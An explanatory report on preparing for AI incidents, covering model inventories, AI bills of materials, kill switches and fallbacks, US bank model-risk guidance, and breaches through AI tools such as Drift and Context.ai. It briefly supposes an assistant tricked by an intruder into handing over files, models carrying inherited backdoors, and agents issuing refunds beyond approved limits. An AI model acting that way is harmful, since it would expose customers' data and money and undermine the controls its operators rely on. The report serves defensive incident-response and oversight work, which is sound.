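# Preparing for AI incidents: model inventories, AI bills of materials and shutoff controls

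## What has to be ready before an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or comes close to causing it, through failure, misuse or attack. The system may be a chatbot that promises customers money the company does not owe them, or an assistant that an intruder has tricked into handing over private files. The staff who have to deal with the event, the responders, often did not build the system and may never have heard of it before the first complaint arrives. In the first hour they face three questions:

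- What is running, and who owns it?
- What is it made of?
- How do we stop it?

Before an AI incident, an organisation needs a model inventory listing what is running, an AI bill of materials listing what each system contains, and shutoff controls to stop a system. An organisation that has to gather this information during an incident may need days, and it cannot build shutoff controls while the system is doing damage.

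### The preparation phase

The 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which yields lessons for the next round of preparation. Preparation covers everything an organisation does before an incident, and the guide's checklist for it includes phone numbers and on-call lists, network diagrams, lists of critical assets, cryptographic hashes of critical files, and clean copies of operating systems and applications to restore from.

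In April 2025, NIST replaced the guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents used to be fairly rare and that a separate team usually finished with one in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. They therefore spread the old preparation phase over three functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework: Govern (policy and roles), Identify (knowledge of assets and risks) and Protect (safeguards). They describe this work as much broader than incident response itself. The people who buy and run systems therefore have to keep the inventory current as part of their ordinary jobs, because a response team that meets only in emergencies will not. Nelson and colleagues recommend inventories of software, services and systems that update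 automatically and include what suppliers provide. They also expect an incident response policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down technology.

The older incident response phases are still used for AI. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a fill-in template for agencies, combines them with NIST's guidance on AI risk and puts preparation first.

The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident that Nelson and colleagues use does not fully fit AI incidents. It centres on unauthorised threats to information systems and on breaches of law or security policy, so it may not cover a chatbot that misquotes a returns policy with no attacker involved. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, counts declining accuracy, harmful outputs and bias as incidents, as well as attacks. Its preparation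 phase calls for a complete inventory of models in production, with their owners, data, risks and criticality, and for inventories of datasets, prompts and dependencies.

### Why an ordinary software list is not enough

An invented furniture retailer has a customer-service assistant on its website that uses two models. A large model from an outside provider writes the replies. The retailer's program requests it by a model alias, a name that the provider can point to a new version without the retailer changing anything. A pinned version stays the same until the retailer picks another. The second model is a fine-tune, an existing model that someone has trained further on additional data. It runs on the retailer's own servers, sorts incoming messages and sends the serious ones to a person. The assistant also has a system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the large model receives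 before any customer's message; an index of company documents to search; two tools, one to look up orders and one to pay refunds; and a content filter that checks each reply.

All of this together is the AI system. Someone can alter any part of it without touching the program code.

| Part | A change that needs no new code | What customers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's model, by alias | The provider points the alias to a newer version | Replies offer goodwill payments more readily |
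| Fine-tune | The retailer retrains it on recent messages | Reports of injuries from a collapsed shelf land among delivery questions |
| System prompt | A manager adds a sentence about settling complaints without a transfer | People who ask for a human do not get one |
| Document index | A colleague uploads an old returns policy | The assistant quotes 60 days where the rule is 30 |
| Tools | An administrator raises the refund limit from $50 to $1,000 | Large refunds go out with no review |
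| Content filter | Its supplier loosens a threshold | A reply includes another customer's address |

Software suppliers can already describe a program with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a standard, machine-readable list of its components and how they depend on one another. For the retailer's program, it would list a web framework, a database driver and the library that sends requests to the provider. None of the changes in the table would alter this list. A responder who checked the code history would find no changes in recent weeks and might reasonably, but wrongly, rule out a recent change as the cause.

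*SoK* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, concludes that responders must treat models, data, prompts, outputs, retrieval sources, tool permissions and decision authority as primary objects of an incident. Almost every item on that list also applies to the furniture shop's assistant. "Decision authority", for example, would cover whether the assistant may grant a refund itself or only propose one.

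### The records

A model inventory is a list that an organisation maintains of the models and AI systems it uses. It records each one's owner, purpose, version and limits on use. US banks have kept such lists of their financial models for years at their supervisors' urging. The retailer's entry for the assistant lists the head of customer service as owner, "answers to questions about orders, deliveries and returns" as the purpose, and two limits: no refund above $50 and no advice about injuries.

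An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) is an SBOM extended to models and datasets. Official documents, including the G7's work on minimum elements, also call it "SBOM for AI". The assistant's AI BOM covers the software libraries, both models, the customer messages used for fine-tuning and the documents in the index. The retailer also includes the system prompt version and the settings of the tools and the filter, so that one document describes the whole assistant.

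Provenance is the record of where a dataset or model came from and what was done to it. For its fine-tuned sorting model, the retailer records which public model it started from, where and when it downloaded that model, which customer messages it used for training, and that staff removed names and addresses first. If the public model later turns out to contain a backdoor, the retailer can see from this record that the sorting model may have inherited it.

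A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. The 2012 NIST guide describes recomputing the hash at intervals and comparing it with the stored one. The retailer stores the hash of the fine-tune's file on the day it approves the model. During an incident, a matching hash shows that the servers still run the approved copy. It does not show that the approved copy was sound, because the hash will still match if an attacker tampered with the model before approval. The retailer cannot use this method for the provider's model because it never holds that file, so it can only record the version name that the provider discloses and the date.

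### The switches

A shutoff control is any means, built in advance, of stopping or restricting an AI system. Many are feature flags, which are settings that software reads while it runs, so staff can change its behaviour without releasing a new version. When the retailer turns off the flag for its refund tool, the assistant still answers questions but cannot issue refunds. A kill switch is a shutoff control, reserved for emergencies, that disables a function at once. The retailer's kill switch turns off the assistant for every customer, and the duty manager may use it at any hour without asking permission.

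A fallback is what users get when the AI function is off, which may be another model, a simpler program, a person or nothing. When the retailer closes the assistant, customers see a contact form and a telephone number. When the fine-tune is off, any message containing a listed word, such as "injury", "fire" or "lawyer", goes straight to staff. This will miss some serious messages, but staff know in advance which kinds. The telephone line works as a fallback only while the retailer employs enough people to answer it, and staffing can fall below that level unnoticed once an assistant handles most of the calls.

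Other companies control some of the shutoff switches. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists separate actions for deployers and providers. A company that deploys AI may need to disable an application, contain a compromised integration or coordinate with its provider. A provider can revoke access, isolate the servers that run a model or return to an earlier, known-safe copy. The retailer should therefore have an emergency contact at its provider and a pinned version of the model that it has already tested, in case the newest one causes problems. It has to handle the shutoff of its fine-tuned model itself. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that developers who publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot in effect decommission the systems that others build from them.

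Shutting off an AI system can also do harm. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2025) draws on his work as head of the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents. He reports that customers improvise. Some kill an agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps) and corrupt data that other systems depend on. Others return to an older model and break the services built around the newer one. In his account, the containment then causes more damage than the attacker did. If the retailer cuts off the refund tool halfway through a payment, an order may show as refunded when no money has moved. Saul recommends agreeing in advance on a decision tree for each component that lists the options (revoke, roll back, isolate, disable, fall back), the harm each would do to the business and the person authorized to accept that harm. His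 slides come from a vendor and give no figures, so they are informed testimony about what goes wrong but little evidence of how often.

He also points out that a list of models would omit the service accounts, keys and access tokens that AI systems use. These are often missing from the inventories that responders consult. The refund tool, for example, needs a key to the payment system. If a thief copies that key, closing the chat window won't stop the theft. Someone has to revoke the key, which requires knowing that it exists and what else relies on it.

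The Coalition for Secure AI offers a sample table of duties in which the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer carries it out, the legal team advises and the communications team is kept informed. The table has no column for the system's business owner, whom Saul wants involved because the owner's department bears the cost. The retailer can settle who decides by stating in its inventory entry who may use each control and whom they must tell.

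### How the records connect

The inventory entry is the place to start. It links to the current AI BOM and lists each shutoff control and the people authorized to use it.

Suppose that on a Saturday morning a customer posts a screenshot of a $640 refund for a sofa she has owned for a year. The responder on call has never worked on the assistant. The inventory entry lists the owner's phone number and the $50 limit, so the responder knows within minutes that the assistant is operating outside its approved use. The responder follows the link to the AI BOM, compares it with the previous week's copy, and finds that the refund limit is now $1,000 and the document index contains an extra returns policy. The responder turns off the refund flag listed in the entry. Customers who want money back now get the form, and the assistant keeps answering delivery questions while staff work out who made the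 two changes.

That comparison requires old copies of the bill of materials. If staff had overwritten it at every change, the responder would have seen the $1,000 limit but not that it was new. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that incident reports include the exact model and system version involved, and notes that change logs can help investigators see whether a recent update introduced the fault. Logging also needs to be in place before an incident. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that without records of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, it can be hard to prove what data someone accessed or how they manipulated the system.

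Responders also need to search in the opposite direction, from a component to every system that contains it, for example when a provider announces a fault in one version of its model. They can find these systems by searching the AI BOMs, and each match should lead back to an inventory entry, an owner and a switch. An organisation with an inventory but no AI BOMs would have to ask every owner, who might not know.

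### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the most widely cited American guidance on AI risk, calls for both an inventory of AI systems and a way to shut them off. NIST released it on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), sets out desired outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. By mid-2026 NIST had marked version 1.0 as under revision but had not replaced it.

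Govern 1.6 says that "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems", with resources that follow the organisation's risk priorities. The online catalogue myctrl.tools, in its entry *GOVERN-1.6*, describes such an inventory as an organised database that may hold system documentation, incident response plans, links to source code and contact details for the people involved. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which suggests further contents for each entry, including data provenance, known issues from bug trackers and incident databases, human oversight roles, and the underlying foundation models with their versions. To record the model and version, the retailer would have to find out which ones its alias refers to.

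Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also requires that people have been assigned this responsibility and understand it, so a switch that nobody feels entitled to use would not meet the requirement. For the assistant, superseding could mean changing the pinned model, disengaging could mean withdrawing the refund tool, and deactivating would mean using the kill switch. Manage 2.1, which covers viable non-AI alternatives, is also relevant to the fallback, as is Govern 6.2, which covers contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems.

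No outcome in the Core mentions a bill of materials. The closest is Map 4.2, which covers documenting the risk controls for a system's components. The Core also doesn't specify how current an inventory must be or how quickly a system must be shut down, and NIST says the Core's actions "do not constitute a checklist". An inventory spreadsheet updated once a year and a shutdown process that needs a week of meetings would both count as mechanisms, but neither would have helped the responder on that Saturday morning.

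## Bank model inventories from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

NIST leaves organisations to decide what an inventory entry contains and who checks it. American bank supervisors settled both questions in 2011 for the statistical models that banks use to price loans, measure risk and set aside capital. Their guidance stayed in place for fifteen years, which probably makes it the longest-running model inventory regime.

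On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that carried it, and the OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2011-12. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017.

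The agencies wanted banks to manage "model risk", the harm that follows when people base decisions on model outputs that are wrong or misused. Even a sound model can do damage if a bank applies it to a product or market it wasn't designed for, so the inventory had to record limits on use as well as technical details.

### What counted as a model, and what the list held

The agencies defined a model as a method that uses theories and assumptions from fields such as statistics, economics, finance and mathematics to turn data into numerical estimates. Some or all of the inputs could be expert judgement, as long as the output was a number. The definition easily covered a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but not a chatbot that answers in sentences. The agencies added in a footnote that banks should also rigorously control qualitative methods outside the definition.

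The inventory had to cover models in use, under development or recently retired. Each department could keep its own list, but one named party had to maintain a list for the whole firm. Any variant that needed its own validation (an independent check that it works as intended) got a separate entry, cross-referenced to the model's other variants. The table lists the information that the agencies suggested for each entry, with an invented example for a mortgage model.

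| Information in the 2011 inventory | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose, and the products it is for | Estimates the chance of default within a year on fixed-rate home loans |
| Actual or expected usage | Loan officers, about 400 applications a week |
| Restrictions on use | Not for loans above $2 million or for holiday homes |
| Type and source of inputs | Income from the application form, credit score from a credit bureau |
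| Underlying components, including other models | A house-price forecast bought from a vendor |
| Outputs and their intended use | A percentage that helps to set the interest rate |
| Whether it is functioning properly | Yes, but it has overestimated defaults among the self-employed since March |
| When it was last updated | 12 January |
| Exceptions to policy | In use until 30 June while validation of the new house-price forecast continues |
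| People responsible for development and validation | Two developers, one validator |
| Completed and planned validation dates | Last November, next November |
| How long it should remain valid | Two years |

These were general guidelines, and a small bank with simple models could record less. Still, several entries would help staff respond to an incident. If the vendor reports a fault in its house-price forecast, the bank can search the component field for every model that relies on it. Staff can check the restrictions to see whether loan officers were using the model outside its approved purpose. They can also look up a recently retired model that they could go back to.

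The agencies' suggested fields leave out some things that a responder would want first. The fields include the people who developed and validated the model but not its owner, whose role the agencies described elsewhere. There is no field for how to stop the model or what to use in its place.

### Who kept the inventory accurate

SR 11-7 divided the work among three groups. The model owner, normally in the business unit that used the model, was accountable for its use and performance. The owner had to make sure that the model had been validated and approved, and had to "promptly identify new or changed models". The inventory's accuracy therefore depended first on people who had some reason not to report new or changed models, because doing so could bring more validation work and new limits. The agencies recognised this kind of bias, warning that users seldom challenge a model whose results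 favour them.

Control staff, who worked separately from the business, had to have the authority to restrict the use of models and monitor any limits. They could temporarily let a business use a model before validation was complete, subject to deadlines or limits on use. This authority was the closest SR 11-7 came to a shutoff control. It established in advance who could restrict a model, but SR 11-7 did not require a technical means of enforcing the restriction or set a deadline for it to take effect.

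Internal auditors then had to assess the accuracy and completeness of the inventory, and to evaluate how the bank set and monitored limits on model use. Accuracy is easier to check than completeness because auditors can compare each entry with the model it describes, but they need other methods to find models that nobody reported. The agencies also barred auditors who had done validation work from judging the overall framework.

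The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to the joint text, called for a review of each model at least once a year. Under the joint text, banks that bought models from vendors had to ask for evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested the product, check the product against their own results, and keep as much knowledge in-house as possible. They also needed contingency plans in case the vendor withdrew the model or stopped supporting it. AI customers face the same problem when a provider retires a model version.

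### The London Whale

Less than ten months after SR 11-7 was issued, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, adopted a new model that later made a losing bet look smaller than it was. In 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its London traders held positions so large that competitors nicknamed one trader the London Whale.

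The model estimated value-at-risk, the most that a portfolio is likely to lose in a day at a stated level of confidence. In January 2012 the office was exceeding its value-at-risk limit. The bank then adopted a new model, and the reported figure fell by about half, from $132 million to $66 million, according to a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The office was back under its limit without having sold anything, and its traders then enlarged the position.

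JPMorgan's management task force reported in January 2013 that the new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying data by hand from one to the next. One formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. The bank's reviewers had approved the model after limited testing, on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but it never did. On 10 May 2012 the bank disclosed heavy losses and returned to the earlier model. Under that model, the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter was $129 million, not the $67 million the bank had published.

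An inventory would probably not have prevented this. The bank knew about the model and its reviewers had examined it, and an inventory entry does not reveal a wrong formula. Back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with what then happened, had a better chance of catching the error, and the agencies had used value-at-risk as their example of back-testing in SR 11-7.

A well-kept inventory entry could still have helped. It would have listed the unfinished automation as an open exception with a deadline, giving control staff a reason to restrict the model when the deadline passed. It would also have shown the change of model next to the sudden halving of reported risk, for anyone who wondered about the cause. Either would have helped only if somebody had read the entry and been willing to act on it. Preparation helped most clearly in May, when the bank still had the earlier model to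 go back to.

### The April 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the handbook its examiners had used for model risk management.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All those supervised by the agencies, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in total assets, and smaller ones with significant exposure to model risk |
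| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only "complex" quantitative methods; no simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and no rule-based software without such theories behind it |
| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one, with suggested fields; includes recently retired models | "Common industry practice"; enough information to understand the risks; models in development or in use |
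| Authority to restrict use | Control staff should have it | No equivalent passage |
| Internal audit | Assesses the inventory's accuracy and completeness | Evaluates whether practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow policy |
| Withdrawal of a vendor's model | Contingency plans | No equivalent passage |

SR 26-2 omits the parts of SR 11-7 that an incident responder would miss most, which are the authority to restrict a model, the check that the inventory is complete, and the plan for losing a vendor. Banks may keep all three, and many large ones presumably will because they built their procedures around the old text, but supervisors no longer spell them out in their guidance on models.

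The agencies also changed the status of the guidance, so non-compliance with SR 26-2 will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they kept the power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't criticize a bank solely for lacking a model inventory.

Another footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope. If a bank ran the furniture retailer's customer-service assistant, the guidance would not cover the large model that writes the replies, but it might cover the fine-tuned model that sorts messages, if that model's scores count as quantitative estimates. The bank's staff would have to work out which rules applied to each part of the system. The agencies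 expect a bank to use its general risk management to determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover.

In April the agencies promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They appear not to have done so by the end of November 2026. The FDIC has separately asked for comment on its examinations of banks' information technology, but this does not replace the joint request. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC's document mentions agentic AI and includes questions about incident response.

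### The dispute over lighter guidance

The argument for revising SR 11-7 starts with how examiners used it. The law firm Davis Polk writes that they long treated the guidance as if it had the force of law, and that many in the industry found it too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. The OCC (2026) presented the revision as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden. Independent validation requires specialists who are in short supply, and a community bank with a few simple models gains little from procedures designed for a bank with thousands. Rules can also discourage banks from adopting better tools. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a commentary in American Banker, describes SR 11-7 as a defence against bad models and says SR 26-2 also recognises the risk of not using models.

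Supporters can defend the exclusion of generative AI on similar grounds. The same commentary suggests that the agencies left it out because any fixed framework would soon be obsolete, and that banks still have to govern these tools. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026) reported her remarks and the OCC's finding that banks were taking a "measured approach", keeping people involved in the workflows and using AI mostly for productivity and customer service. The OCC also expected that banks might extend these tools to material financial decisions, which would make their measured start less reassuring.

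Critics say the agencies removed a structure just as banks needed one. Another commentary in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers must now sort out the problems of AI, especially agents, for themselves. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked regulators to scrap a wider set of policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. She said these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

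Neither side has much data. In SR 26-2 the agencies cite supervisory experience and industry feedback but give no figures on what the old regime cost or what failures it prevented. For incident readiness, the case for lighter treatment is stronger for validation than for the inventory, because validating every model annually costs far more than keeping a current list of what a bank runs, who owns it and who may stop it.

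### What examiners ask about shutting AI down

Examiners continued to ask about AI after the agencies left the newest kinds out of the guidance. In June 2026, Reuters reported in *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun using routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Reuters cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter. The examiners also asked about vendors, plans for failures, and whether banks had "kill switches". According to a fuller account in The Daily Record (2026), they also wanted to know who had the authority to intervene.

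The sources said regulators were trying to understand banks' practices and were not yet prescribing any. The OCC did not respond to Reuters and the Federal Reserve declined to comment, so the account rests on people whose positions and motives readers cannot judge. A second Reuters report in October, carried by Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), is consistent with that account. By then the FDIC was also asking questions, and the subjects included how banks could shut down autonomous systems and whether they could audit an agent's decisions. One source said euro zone supervisors were asking banks to map AI across their own businesses and suppliers, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. The same source said significant gaps remained at some firms.

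A survey suggests that American bankers also have doubts. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, asked 230 US banking professionals which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. Of these, 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker added the two figures for its headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, but the survey cannot support that claim. A banker may choose kill switches as the weakest of several well-prepared areas, and one who chooses reporting may work at a bank with no kill switch.

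On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a written framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, in a bulletin called *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the federal government's new name for AI, which an executive order introduced that autumn. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, while SR 26-2 covers the rest (OCC, 2026). The framework's main principle is that controls could grow stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse increase, however simple the technology. The OCC gives the example of a rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

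The OCC's framework brought back some of what the agencies dropped in April, but for the systems that SR 26-2 left out. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's guide for banks, describes an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fail-over arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists arrangements that a bank may document and test for more consequential or autonomous uses, such as containment, suspension, fallback and recovery. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) includes kill switches for agents that act incorrectly among the framework's notable themes.

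The OCC's framework creates no new requirements and mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. It applies only to institutions the OCC supervises. A state-chartered bank supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC may face similar questions from its examiners with no published framework to prepare from.

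### How the bank precedent fits AI

Much of the 2011 regime would work for AI with little change. The retailer's assistant needs an owner who must report changes, a record of its limits, and someone outside customer service who may restrict it. It also needs an auditor to check whether the list is complete. The retailer could also copy the rule about retired models by keeping the last tested configuration on the list until the new one has proved reliable.

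SR 11-7's rule for what counts as one entry is harder to carry over. It gave each model an entry, and a variant its own entry if it needed separate validation. The assistant contains two models, and a new sentence in its system prompt can change its behaviour more than a new version of either. Creating an entry for every such edit would soon make the list unusable, but if no edit created one, the existing entry would gradually stop describing the system customers use. The OCC's November approach of one entry for each use avoids part of the problem, because the purpose and owner stay the same while the components change. The components belong in the AI BOM, which needs a new version at every edit. For services that a provider runs, Mayer Brown advises banks to treat each agent the provider deploys as a separate use.

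Periodic validation also assumes that a bank is still running the model it tested. SR 11-7 did require banks to validate material changes, but a model's owner cannot report a change that the provider made behind an alias. According to Steptoe, the OCC recognises that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient when updates, prompts or third parties can alter a system's behaviour, or when the same input can produce different outputs. Pinning the model to a tested version helps keep it unchanged, but the provider will eventually retire that version, and the bank will then need the contingency plan that SR 11-7 called for and SR 26-2 does not mention.

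Agents differ most from the models the agencies had in mind in 2011. Those models produced estimates that people read and then acted on, so a bank could restrict a model by telling loan officers to ignore its number. An agent that issues refunds or moves money acts on its own output. Its inventory entry has to list the accounts it can reach and the actions it may take, and restricting it means cutting off that access, possibly within minutes. Mayer Brown reports an OCC suggestion that suits agents well: a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. Under that rule, the retailer's staff would have to investigate a refund above the $50 limit even if the customer deserved the money.

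## Finding AI tools that are missing from the inventory

SR 11-7 relied on model owners to report new models and on auditors to notice any that went unreported. That works less well for a tool that any employee can start using in a minute with a work email address. Shadow AI means AI tools, models or agents that people use inside an organisation without its approval or knowledge. A responder who searches the inventory for such a tool will find nothing, and may wrongly conclude that the organisation doesn't use it. An approved tool can cause a similar problem if its entry omits the accounts it can access.

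### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and find possible buyers. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, acquired it in 2024. Many companies that used Drift connected it to Salesforce, the online service where they kept their customer records, by giving it an access token. An access token is a string of characters, usually issued under a standard called OAuth, that lets one program into another without a password. Unless the company adds restrictions, a token works for anyone who holds it until it expires or someone revokes it.

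According to The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub*, the incident response firm Mandiant found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's code account from March to June 2025 and took these tokens from Drift's cloud servers. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the resulting thefts from customers' Salesforce accounts to between 8 and 18 August. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that more than 700 customers were targeted.

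The fullest account by a victim comes from Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites. The thief entered its Salesforce account on 12 August, spent two days learning how it was organised, and on 17 August copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. On 20 August Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers and posted a notice on its website. Cloudflare had no indication that the notice concerned it, and began to respond only when Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August.

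They then had to work out what the thief had taken and what it could unlock. Customers had sometimes pasted passwords and keys into the free text of the support cases. Cloudflare wrote tools to scan the text and found 104 of its own access tokens, which it replaced. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

If Cloudflare's inventory had listed Drift and its access to the support cases, and someone had been responsible for following Salesloft's notices, Cloudflare could have started searching for exposed keys on 20 August. That could have shortened the response, but it would not have prevented the theft, because the data had been taken three days before Salesloft published its notice.

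Salesloft at first indicated that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thief had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. Customers could find their connections on a settings page inside Drift, but a company that had stopped using Drift might not have been able to open that page.

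Former Drift customers were still exposed. Zscaler, a security company, had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but its token was still active. Its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that the company had delayed retiring the token until the end of August to make sure that nothing still used it. SpyCloud, which tracks stolen credentials and was a past customer of both Salesloft and Drift, had to search all its systems and cloud tools for leftover connections, according to its *Salesloft Drift Incident*. Both cases support keeping a retired tool on the inventory until someone has confirmed that its access is gone, as SR 11-7 advised for models.

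Okta, which makes software for managing logins, had the easiest time. Its staff knew the company used Drift and checked their logs as soon as warnings appeared. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried a stolen token on the company's Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta sells security products and benefits from the comparison, but Curry also named address limits among Zscaler's lessons. Staff must set up the restriction by hand for each service, and many services don't offer it.

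### A tool that nobody had bought

Cloudflare and Okta had chosen to use Drift, but Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and applications for other companies, was breached through a tool it had never chosen. In April 2026 it disclosed that the attack began at Context.ai, a small AI company that made a tool a Vercel employee was using. The attacker took over the employee's Google work account, moved from there into Vercel's systems, and read some of the settings that customers had stored, which can include passwords and keys.

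Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) explains how the tool got this access. In June 2025 the company released an "AI Office Suite" for consumers, whose agents could write documents and act in the user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai says Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed this. Context.ai has an interest in sharing the blame, and Vercel's bulletin does not address the claim.

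Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so there was no contract or contact person. Context.ai found the intrusion in March, investigated it, told one customer that it knew was affected and shut down the consumer product. It learned only on 19 April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' access tokens. Vercel could not have relied on a warning from Context.ai, which did not know that Vercel needed one.

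Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* describes this as a gap in definition rather than in procurement. A company that checks only its vendors will miss a tool it has no purchase order for. If its inventory instead covers anything that can read company mail or files, the tool belongs there as soon as an employee clicks "Allow All".

Vercel also published the identifier that Google assigns to Context.ai's application and asked other companies to look for it in their own accounts. An administrator can do this in minutes. According to Securonix's *Vercel April 2026 Security Breach* (2026), the Google Workspace console lists the outside applications that have accessed the company's accounts. Vercel's administrators could presumably have opened the same list before the attack, although they would have had to spot one unfamiliar application among many.

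### Where to look

The table lists six common places to search for unlisted AI tools. For each, it gives an invented example of a tool the search finds at the furniture retailer, and a tool the same search would miss.

| Search | A find at the retailer | A tool it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network and DNS logs | Fourteen office laptops visit a chatbot site every day | The same chatbot on a buyer's own phone |
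| Browser and device scans | A browser extension on the designers' laptops that summarises web pages | A website that needs no installation |
| Access grants | A note-taking tool that can read three managers' mail | A tool that staff joined with a private address |
| Expense and cloud bills | A $20 monthly subscription in the marketing budget | The free version of the same tool |
| API keys in code | A script that sends sales figures to a model provider | A script that exists only on an analyst's laptop |
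| Staff survey with an amnesty | A warehouse supervisor who translates delivery notes with a phone app | A tool whose only user has left |

**Network and DNS logs.** The Domain Name System (DNS) turns the name of a website into a numerical address, so a company's DNS log holds the name of nearly every service its devices have contacted. Staff can compare the log with a list of known AI services, which they have to keep up to date. The log shows that a laptop contacted a chatbot, but not what the user typed or whether it concerned work. It is weakest where one online service connects directly to another. Neither Drift's requests to Salesforce nor the thief's crossed the office networks of Drift's customers. Cloudflare says that logs of traffic between third parties can be hard to capture but that security teams need them. An AI feature inside a product the company already uses is also hard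 to spot, because it may share the product's address.

**Browser and device scans.** Most companies already have software that lists the programs on each work computer, and it can often list browser extensions too. Some extensions can read every page the user opens, including pages behind a login. A scan may also find a model that someone has downloaded and runs locally, which produces no network traffic after the download. Scans are also useful during an incident. Cloudflare's staff removed Salesloft software and browser extensions from the company's systems two days after hearing of the theft. Scans normally can't reach personal computers, where people who expect to be refused are most likely to install a tool.

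**Access grants to mail and file accounts.** The list of applications with access to staff accounts would have been the best place to find the Vercel employee's tool. Each grant normally records the application, who approved it and what it may do, so staff can start with the applications that can read all of someone's mail. Grants remain after people stop using a tool, so the list also shows forgotten tools that no longer appear in logs. Each service keeps its own list, so a check of Google accounts would not have revealed a token for Salesforce. Old service accounts are also worth checking. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that attackers have often abused ones without a clear owner.

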